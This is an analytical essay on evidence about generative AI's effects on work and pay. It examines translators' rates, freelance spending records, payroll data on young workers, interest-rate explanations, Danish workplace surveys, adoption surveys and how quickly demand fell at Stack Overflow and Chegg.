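Employment counts don't capture most of these changes, because a translator who earns half as much per word still counts as one translator. The Bureau's wage figures leave out the self-employed, and for most employees they show hourly pay multiplied by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. Someone whose hours fell from 40 a week to 20 at the same hourly pay would appear to earn as much as before. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, which counts more people in the occupation than the Bureau does, gives an average salary of only $47,046 for 2024.

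Translators know how their rates and hours have changed, but survey questions are often about something vaguer. Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes. This is a forecast by people with good reason to worry, and it doesn't show that any of them had already lost income. A question that mentions AI may also lead people to blame it for a bad year that had other causes. Asking translators what they charged per word in 2022 and what they charge now would be more informative.

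Survey results also depend on who replies. Suppose a union has 1,000 translators, of whom 300 have lost work to AI. If 40% of those 300 answer its survey but only 10% of the other 700 do, there are 120 replies from people who lost work and 70 from people who didn't. Then 63% of respondents would have lost work, compared with 30% of all members. People who have already given up translating are unlikely to be on the mailing list, which biases the results in the other direction.

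The market research firm CSA surveyed translators before the largest reported losses, and many were already pessimistic. One who wrote "It's a declining business" still earned decent money as a specialist in finance, technology and agriculture, but was setting up an unrelated company to replace that income. An employment count would include this person until they stopped translating. The 2025 edition of ELIS, a European survey of language professionals, documented the move to post-editing, so that change extends beyond the translators interviewed. But the reported cuts of 50% and 70% come from individual translators and may not be typical.

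### Why translators seemed safe in 2023

Translators had already competed with machines for years when ChatGPT came out, so people in other professions could take some comfort from their example. The founder of a company that translates video games told Lee in 2023 that people had been predicting the end of his trade for a decade. Lee reported that the number of interpreters and translators rose 19% between 2010 and 2021, while their median pay after inflation fell 8%. He concluded that automation takes decades rather than years. Early in 2024 the language-learning app Duolingo became known for cutting translators, but that June Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) examined why so many translators still had work.

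Lee's account was reasonable, but his counts include the self-employed. The number of translators working as employees had already fallen 11% between 2019 and 2021. He also slightly exaggerated the fall in pay, because 2021 was an unusually low year. By 2023, median pay was about 5% below its 2010 level after inflation.

One reason Lee gave for translators' survival was that cheaper translation leads people to translate more. An analyst at CSA, Arle Lommel, estimated that post-editing cost clients about 60% as much as ordinary translation. At that price, clients have to buy two-thirds more text before they spend as much as they used to:

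1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

This may well have happened. CSA estimated that worldwide revenue from translation, interpreting and related services grew by 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022. But some of this revenue goes to agencies and software companies, and more text creates work for translators only if someone pays them to read it. The Financial Times reports that more companies are now dropping post-editing and using machine translations unedited, so the amount of text they translate could grow without creating any work for translators.

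Another reason was that mistakes in law and medicine can have serious consequences. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents between English and Spanish, told Lee that ChatGPT would translate a legal "trust" as *confianza*, which means confidence in someone. There are 20 or 30 ways to translate the legal term, and choosing among them requires knowing both legal systems. Some of her documents also go to courts or government agencies that require an expert's signature.

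The later cases suggest that when mistakes would be expensive, translators are more likely to keep their role than their rates. The translator whose agencies halved their rates worked on legal and financial texts, and Pintat specialised in medical technology and pharmaceuticals. Their clients still wanted a person to check the text, but paid that person less. A legal requirement for a signature probably protects translators better, because clients can't choose to go without it.

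The loss of work after Google's 2016–17 upgrade shows that the quality of the software matters. But better software doesn't easily explain the complaints about post-editing. If better drafts were the only reason for lower rates, translators would finish faster and their hourly earnings would hold up. The translators who spoke to the Financial Times said that they had to rush to maintain their hourly rate, and that thorough checking took longer than the agencies assumed.

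So clients and agencies probably also changed their minds about what a translation is worth. Lommel pointed out in 2023 that many uses don't need perfect accuracy, and that the usual alternative to a poor translation is no translation. ChatGPT may have persuaded more buyers that this was true of their own documents. Their growing satisfaction with machine translation fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real improvement in quality. Showing today's buyers a translation from 2019 software, without telling them its age, would help distinguish the two explanations. If they accepted it, their standards must have changed.

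## Evidence on employees from company spending and payroll records

The losses described so far fell mainly on website owners, freelancers and artists, but most workers are employees. It is harder to tell whether employees have lost work too, because employers rarely record why they left a vacancy unfilled. Economists have looked for evidence in company spending and payroll records.

### What companies stopped buying

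*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an American company that sells software for managing business expenses. Stevens works at Ramp and could see how much each customer spent on seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

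These records fill a real gap, because the studies of freelance platforms could see jobs disappear but not what the clients did instead. But they probably exaggerate how much freelance work AI replaced. Stevens included only companies that had bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and a company that needed a new website that spring may not have needed another. If a fifth of buyers stop each year for ordinary reasons, the share that has stopped after three years is

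1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

without any help from AI. Following an earlier group of buyers from 2018 to 2021 would show how much turnover is normal, but the records begin in 2021. Companies that started buying later aren't in the sample, so they can't make up for those that stopped. Elsewhere they probably did, since neither Upwork's nor Fiverr's revenue fell over roughly the same period.

A share of spending can also fall because the total grows, for example when a company starts paying its rent and insurance through Ramp too. Stevens reports that spending on the marketplaces began to shrink in dollars only in the third quarter of 2024, so growth in other spending must explain much of the earlier fall in their share.

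For his main estimate, Stevens sorted the companies into four groups by how much of their spending went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the heaviest buyers than among the lightest, and the AI companies' share had risen by 0.8 points more. The heaviest buyers also increased their AI spending earlier. We would expect all of this if companies were replacing freelancers with AI.

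But the heaviest buyers also had the most room to reduce the share of their spending that went to freelancers. A start-up that spends 20% of its money on a freelance designer in one busy quarter will see that share drop by 20 points when the design is finished, whereas a company that spends 0.5% can't drop by more than half a point. The heaviest buyers also show a pre-trend, having spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022. Stevens acknowledges this and answers that the later drop was much larger and lasted. That is true, but a return to normal after an unusual quarter would also produce a large, lasting drop.

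Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for controlling costs. A reader of its newsletter raised a different objection to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*. The reader wrote that marketplaces are the cheap end of freelancing, and that most companies they knew had hired more contractors over the previous two years, usually for ongoing work that the companies arranged directly.

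### Three cents or five

Stevens estimates that when the heaviest buyers spent $1 less on freelancers, they spent $0.03 more on AI, and says this implies a saving of 20 to 25 times. These numbers don't fit together. The two changes he reports give

0.8 / 15 ≈ 0.053

or about five cents, and rounding could bring this down only to 4.8. A saving of 20 to 25 times also means four or five cents, while three cents would mean a saving of 33 times. Stevens recalculated the ratio on 500 random resamples of the data, which may have produced a different typical value, but he doesn't explain the discrepancy. Five cents seems the safer figure.

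The five-cent estimate still isn't the cost of having AI do a dollar's worth of freelance work. In the second-heaviest group of buyers, the figure was $0.30, which would make AI only about three times cheaper, and Stevens thinks the true figure is somewhere in between. If half of the 15-point fall was ordinary turnover, AI replaced only 7.5 points of spending, and the estimate rises from five cents to eleven. It also leaves out spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the wages of the employee who now writes the chatbot's instructions.

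Across all the companies, AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 percentage points while the freelance marketplaces' share fell by only 0.52, so most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere. Stevens warns that his results don't measure what happens to employment as a whole.

### AI spending and headcount

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) studied employees directly in a later Ramp paper, *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*. They matched the payment records of 21,559 American companies to workforce figures that Revelio Labs reconstructs from online professional profiles. They counted a company as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. After grouping adopters by their AI spending per employee in those months, they compared them with similar companies that adopted AI later.

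In the two years after adoption, headcount grew by about 10% more among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, and entry-level headcount by 12% more. The other adopters showed no detectable change in either. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that this counters predictions of broad job losses, and advise scepticism when chief executives blame layoffs on AI.

AI probably did not cause much of this growth. The high spenders had 27 employees on average and spent about $34 a month on AI for each, or roughly $900 a month in total. The estimated effect on their headcount reaches 57% two years after adoption, which seems too large for so little spending. More likely, many were start-ups that had money to spend and used it both to hire people and to buy AI. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of adopters, compared with 9.5% of companies that never adopted AI. The high spenders' headcount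 also differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the eleven pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues checked.

Their measure of spending may make this worse because it divides AI spending by the number of employees before adoption. A company that hires ten people in the three months after adoption and buys each of them an AI subscription therefore looks like a heavier user. The growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies.

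Most of the employees worked for companies that spent less on AI. Multiplying the number of companies in each group by their average size gives about 768,000 people at these companies and 44,000 at the heavy spenders. At the lighter spenders, the share of staff in entry-level jobs fell by half a percentage point. A growing company may also take customers from rivals, which then need fewer people. So the paper is fair evidence that Ramp's customers don't usually shrink soon after they start paying for AI, but weak evidence about the total number of jobs. It is also compatible with the first paper, since a start-up can stop using a freelance copywriter and still hire a salesperson.

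### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of losses among employees comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of companies. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into five groups.

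The study became famous for a 16% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. This figure used data up to September 2025, and an earlier version had put the fall at 13%. The revision of August 2026 leads with 19%, but on a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three:

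0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in about a year. The earlier 16% estimate is not directly comparable. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

The older figures came from a model that compared occupations within the same company, to rule out the possibility that exposed workers were just employed by companies in trouble. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the change affected this model's results more than those of the simple comparison. The model still points to a decline, but less precisely, so the 16% is now one of the study's less secure numbers.

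Nothing similar happened to experienced workers. Total employment at these companies grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed unusual numbers of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the others.

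Young workers' employment fell in occupations where, according to usage data, people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. This is the best reason to suspect that AI contributed to the decline, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this difference.

But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for some of these differences. It covers companies with records back to 2018.

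| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and it is hard to say which estimate is better. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as what they missed during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range and stress that neither is causal.

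The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and lost that gain by November 2022. If the decline had only been a reversal of the pandemic gain, it would have stopped there, but exposed occupations then fell another 17 points behind.

ADP's clients are larger than the average American company, and the pattern is much weaker in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is representative. The gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points in the survey, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, partly because the Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Young people probably lost ground in office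 jobs, but some of those ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar work at companies outside the ADP sample.

### Interest rates and the business cycle

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that this explains young workers' troubles better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but their evidence on timing is good.

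Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and OpenAI didn't start selling its version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses were planning to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

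They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to hit only the young. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or loses their job for a year, the youngest group, aged 22 to 25, shrinks by a quarter. Its 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, but no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

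This arithmetic holds whatever causes the freeze. If AI led companies to hire fewer people of every age, the loss would still appear first among the youngest. The example therefore weakens the claim that AI replaces beginners in particular, but not the claim that AI reduced hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel, which also suggests that employers weren't singling out beginners.

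Interest rates explain the later years less well. The gap among young workers kept widening until mid-2026, although rates had stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates also hardly changes the estimate in the table. That test is limited, however, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. It may miss how software companies respond when their investors become cautious. In a separate reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affect employment overall but not that they explain the disproportionate decline in entry-level hiring.

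The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, the declines with the fullest set of controls become statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. Most plausibly, interest rates started the slump in hiring and AI contributed later.

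Other evidence points to a broader problem for young people. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers struggle to get in. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that young adults' employment rates have grown more slowly than other workers' at every level of education. AI alone would not explain this, because people without degrees tend to work in less exposed occupations. But the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the states around St. Louis to "AI job demand".

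### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

All of these American comparisons are limited by their use of exposure scores, which measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked actual use in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not.

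Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Hours worked at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also did not change relative to other workplaces.

Young Danes had lost ground in several exposed occupations, much as young Americans had. But their share of employment did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than about a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so these workplaces could have lowered the overall share by at most

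0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14

percentage points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption by employers explains at most a quarter of it.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for young workers' losses up to 2024, but the comparison has two weaknesses. About 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used one at work, so the comparison group included AI users. The comparison could also miss employers that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon.

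A company can lose work to AI that it doesn't use itself. Chegg cut 388 jobs because students had gone elsewhere, and it would have lost those students whether or not its own staff used chatbots. Comparing employers that adopt AI with those that don't can't detect such losses if they fall on both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects of this kind must be small, partly because employment in the 11 occupations as a whole kept pace with the rest of the Danish economy. That suggests little harm to the average occupation, but a few ruined companies would hardly change the totals. Their records also end in December 2024, and the American gap widened for at least another eighteen months.

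### Why total employment has barely moved

In 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible break in American employment trends since ChatGPT's release, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report. This doesn't contradict the losses on freelance platforms or even the payroll study, because an effect can be severe for a small group and invisible in the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. If AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth between exposed and less exposed occupations, it reduced total employment in the sample by

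0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9%

over three and a half years. The national effect would probably be smaller, since exposed occupations are more common in the sample than in the country.

Freelance marketplaces are smaller still. At the mid-2026 rate, clients worldwide spend about $3.9 billion a year through Upwork. American employees earn about $10.8 trillion a year, so losing all of that spending would equal only 0.04% of their pay. Even the companies in Ramp's sample, all of which had bought freelance work, spent less than 1% of their money on the marketplaces in 2021.

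Employees also do many different tasks, so saving time on one of them doesn't make the person unnecessary. Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employers can also redesign the job, which a client who wants one product description cannot do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measured how much of the work described in 9.4 million American job advertisements AI could do or speed up. This share fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 on, about 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39.5% from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of job.

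Finally, employers can reduce their workforce without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 20 leave and 20 join in a normal year. If AI leads it to hire a fifth fewer people, 16 join and it has 96 employees at the end of the year, a fall of only 4%. By contrast, if clients hire freelancers a fifth less often, the freelancers lose a fifth of their work almost at once.

If the company keeps hiring only 16 people a year while a fifth of its staff leave each year, it will have about 90 employees after three years and eventually settle at 80, so employees will end up losing as much as the freelancers did. The decline may take longer in practice, because American workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022. If AI were reducing hiring in this way, we would expect the gap among young workers to widen steadily, as it has, but a long hiring slump with any other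 cause would look much the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence that layoffs have risen among graduates in exposed occupations in California.

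## How fast the losses came compared with adoption

A freelancer can lose a large share of their clients in a few months, while a company that hires slightly fewer people each year may take a decade to shrink its staff by the same proportion. To compare the speed of such losses with the spread of AI, it helps to separate four dates for each task: when AI becomes able to do it, when people first try AI for it, when they start using AI for it regularly, and when a seller loses income.

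For programming questions, adoption and losses came close together. Stack Overflow's posts began to fall steadily relative to similar sites about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. By then, many programmers must have been using it regularly. For homework, the gap was longer. Chegg noticed a jump in students' interest in ChatGPT in March 2023, but its revenue at the end of that year was only 8% lower than a year earlier, and its worst year was 2025. For translation, the gap was longer still. Google's neural software was good enough to replace some freelance work in 2016–17, yet American employers had more translators and interpreters on staff in 2019 than in 2011.

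The date when AI becomes able to do a task is the hardest to determine, because it depends on how good the work has to be. Software may translate a menu well enough years before it can translate a contract. Some of the delay at Chegg may be the time chatbots took to become reliable at chemistry.

### How many people use AI

Surveys of AI adoption mostly measure the two middle dates, and many of them don't separate people who have tried AI from people who use it regularly. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed Americans every quarter, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also ask whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who says yes to either question counts as a user, as does anyone without a job who says they use it. The share of users among adults aged 18 to 64 rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to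 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who use it for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2%, according to the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

These questions don't measure how often people use AI. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, called the first paper from this survey a "hype case study" (Fortune, 2024). The paper's headline figure of about 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month, while the paper itself estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

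Regular use has grown too. In November 2025, 35.2% of workers in the same survey had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 26.3% a year earlier, and about 12% had used it every day (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

A separate government survey gives similar figures for regular use. In March 2026, about 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of these, 30% had not used it in the last week and 24% had used it every day. As shares of all workers, that makes

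0.55 × 0.70 ≈ 39% in the last week, and 0.55 × 0.24 ≈ 13% every day

The 55% is higher than the figure from Bick and colleagues, probably because the Census Bureau lists specific tasks, which may jog people's memories, and counts older kinds of AI such as voice recognition.

Some newer numbers are harder to believe. In a survey reported by PPC Land (2026), the share of American adults using a chatbot every week rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share who used generative AI *at all* rose by only four points over roughly the same period, to 61.8%, even though that survey leaves out people over 64, who probably use it less.

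People can use AI for a task without displacing anyone. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, asked 1,106 workers whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said yes for at least one of ten tasks. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1%. The coworker may have moved on to other work, so even this question doesn't measure how many people lost income.

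### Why surveys of businesses give lower figures

The main survey of American businesses comes from the Census Bureau, which asks every two weeks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. It has changed the wording twice:

| Period | What the question asks about | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
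| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| Since then | "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The early figures come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) and the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the newest wording follows an executive order on what federal agencies should call AI. The new wording doesn't seem to have changed the answers much.

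The jump in November 2025 came from a broader survey question, not a sudden rush to adopt AI. The old question missed businesses that used AI only for marketing or accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 21% of European firms with AI use it for production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales. From the European figures, it estimates that a broader question would put AI use at 34% of American businesses. The actual figure was 17%, so wording explains a good part of the gap between worker and business adoption, but apparently less than the estimate implied. The European survey also names eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of software they would otherwise forget.

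A larger reason for the gap is that the Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small. Allen reports that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only about 27% of workers. Large firms use AI more. In Willison's averages up to early October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

The AI adoption rate depends on whether it counts firms, workers who use AI, or workers whose employer uses it. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth firm has 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 35% of workers use it, and 70% of workers have an employer that uses it. Allen's comparison of three surveys from late 2025 shows the same pattern, with 18% of firms using AI, 41% of workers using it, and 78% of the labour force at firms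 that use it.

The 78% is from a survey of senior executives and may be too high, because executives are under some pressure to say they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, weights answers to the Census Bureau's own survey by employment and gets 32%. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but this estimate is based on payment records from Ramp's customers, who probably adopt new software earlier than most businesses.

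Most employers report that AI has not yet changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how using AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased, and 95.7% saw no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, in which nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years. These surveys may miss job losses like Chegg's, which came from its customers' use of AI.

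### Rich and poor countries

AI has spread much less in poor countries. In April 2025 about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to estimates from web traffic by Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*

The gap between whole populations is even wider, because fewer people in poor countries are online. If 90% of people in a rich country and 30% in a poor one use the internet, for example, then at these adoption rates 21.6% of the first population and 0.21% of the second use ChatGPT, a ratio of about 100 instead of 34. The figure for upper-middle-income countries is less informative about AI in general, because the group includes China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT and the traffic data are poor.

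Low adoption at home doesn't protect people who sell abroad. Nairobi's ghostwriters, for example, lost their trade because students in rich countries switched to chatbots.

### How quickly demand halved

A halving time puts losses of different sizes on one scale. If a quantity falls from N₀ to N₁ over a time t, then at a constant rate it halves every

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₀ / N₁)

Chegg's revenue, for instance, fell from $143.5 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $72.7 million a year later:

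12 × 0.693 / ln(143.5 / 72.7) ≈ 12 months

The same formula gives very different results for the other cases:

| What fell | Period | Change | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow's new questions | 2022 to 2025 | −92% | 10 months |
| Chegg's revenue | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | −49% | 12 months |
| Freelance marketplaces' share of spending by companies in Ramp's sample | Q4 2021 to Q3 2025 | −79% | 20 months |
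| Translators' and interpreters' share of American employment | Five years (assumed) | −20% | 15½ years |

The halving time in the last row depends on when the fall began. It is about 18½ years if the fall took six years, from May 2019 to May 2025.

The table gives only a rough ranking. Chegg's figure covers its worst year. At the rate of decline in the first year after ChatGPT's release, its revenue would have taken more than eight years to halve. The Ramp figure starts a year before ChatGPT's release and partly reflects ordinary turnover and growth in other spending. The marketplaces' own revenue has fallen much more slowly. At the past year's rates, Fiverr's marketplace revenue would halve in about two and a half years and Upwork's revenue in more than eight.

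Employment also can't fall as fast as the number of questions programmers post, because a programmer decides each time whether to post, while most people who had a job last year still have it. If 10% of translators leave the occupation every year and employers stop hiring, the number of translators still takes 6.6 years to halve.

A constant rate fits Stack Overflow particularly badly because its decline sped up. The halving time was about 16 months between 2022 and 2023, 12 months between 2023 and 2024, and 6 months between 2024 and 2025. Halving every ten months would have left about 251,000 questions in 2024, but the site received 399,000. Starting from the 2025 average, the same pace would have left about 3,800 questions in July 2026, but the site received 1,442. Part of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Relative to the 2020–22 trend, the number of questions halved about every 12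 months.

A site like this may decline faster as it empties, since people have less reason to ask questions when few others are left to answer them. Chatbots also kept improving. An estimate based on the first year would have greatly understated the decline by the third.

### Why some sellers lost customers faster

How fast the losses came seems to depend most on whether one person can decide alone to switch to a language model. Programmers and students can, but most of the translators in the employment figures work for agencies, schools and hospitals, where job losses from better machines also depend on managers, budgets and contracts.

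Translation allows a fairer test because people do the same work both as freelancers and as employees. New translation projects on freelance marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while employment of translators fell at a rate that would take about fifteen years to halve it. Some of this difference arises because the first figure counts new projects and the second counts people in jobs. But employment could have halved in under seven years if employers had stopped hiring, so they must have kept replacing many of the translators who left.

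Chegg also sells both to individuals and through employers. Its homework revenue, which comes from individual students, halved in about ten months. Revenue from its language and workplace courses, which it increasingly sells through employers, was only 6% lower in the latest quarter than a year earlier. Courses are also harder to replace than homework answers, which may explain some of the difference.

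People don't always switch to a language model just because they can do so on their own. Anyone could have stopped asking for advice on Reddit, yet posting in its advice communities rose slightly in the six months after ChatGPT came out. People may want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing.

The order of the halving times also fits how serious an error is in each case. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and often see within seconds whether it works, and a wrong homework answer loses a student a few marks, but a mistranslated contract can be very expensive. The risk of serious errors may protect jobs much more than pay, though. If an agency halves a translator's rate over three years and she does the same amount of work, her income also halves in three years, but the employment figures show no loss.

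Price explains little about how fast the losses came. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, which is free, halved every ten months, while quarterly revenue at Chegg, which charges for subscriptions, halved about every two years. Subscriptions delay a loss, but chatbots must also have had advantages over Stack Overflow other than price. Free AI also doesn't always cause quick losses for the people it competes with, since Google Translate was free throughout the years when translators' employment was growing.

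### Is AI spreading slowly or quickly?

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did, even if the models improve very fast. In his slides for a talk, included in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that transformative effects will happen "over decades".

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from a new ability to its effects into four stages. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models can't remove the limits on the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

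This matters for AI progress as well as for jobs. *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of their original essay, points out that in their account each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Another response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that the essay understates AI's impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to AI without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that GPT-5 greatly increased this use because it chose the right model automatically. This happened without most users learning anything new or any organisation changing, so some barriers to adoption are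 evidently just awkward menus, which a company can fix in one update.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that AI has spread rapidly. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster. Extrapolating that trend, Epoch AI estimated that a technology released in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10½ to reach 30%. ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 10% of the American population in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

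This comparison favors ChatGPT. People could use it without wiring a house or buying a new device, and only about 5% of its users were paying for it in April 2025. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its historical figures count households instead of people. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticize the popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users faster than Instagram or Spotify. A social network is of little use until other people join, and Spotify was initially open only to invited users. But a technology that runs on phones people already own can spread faster than electricity did. The chart is therefore less misleading about how soon ChatGPT might affect a competitor than about how much people like ChatGPT.

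Narayanan and Kapoor can explain the fast losses at Stack Overflow and Chegg by saying that individual users skip the slowest stage of diffusion. A student who copies an answer doesn't need a new workflow or a change in the law. This is plausible, and it fits the difference between freelance and salaried translators. But it means that an organisation that is slow to adopt AI delays only the effects of its own adoption, and can still be hurt quickly when its customers adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to say in advance where diffusion should be slow, because if a task counts as unimportant only after AI has taken it over, no fast loss could count against their view.

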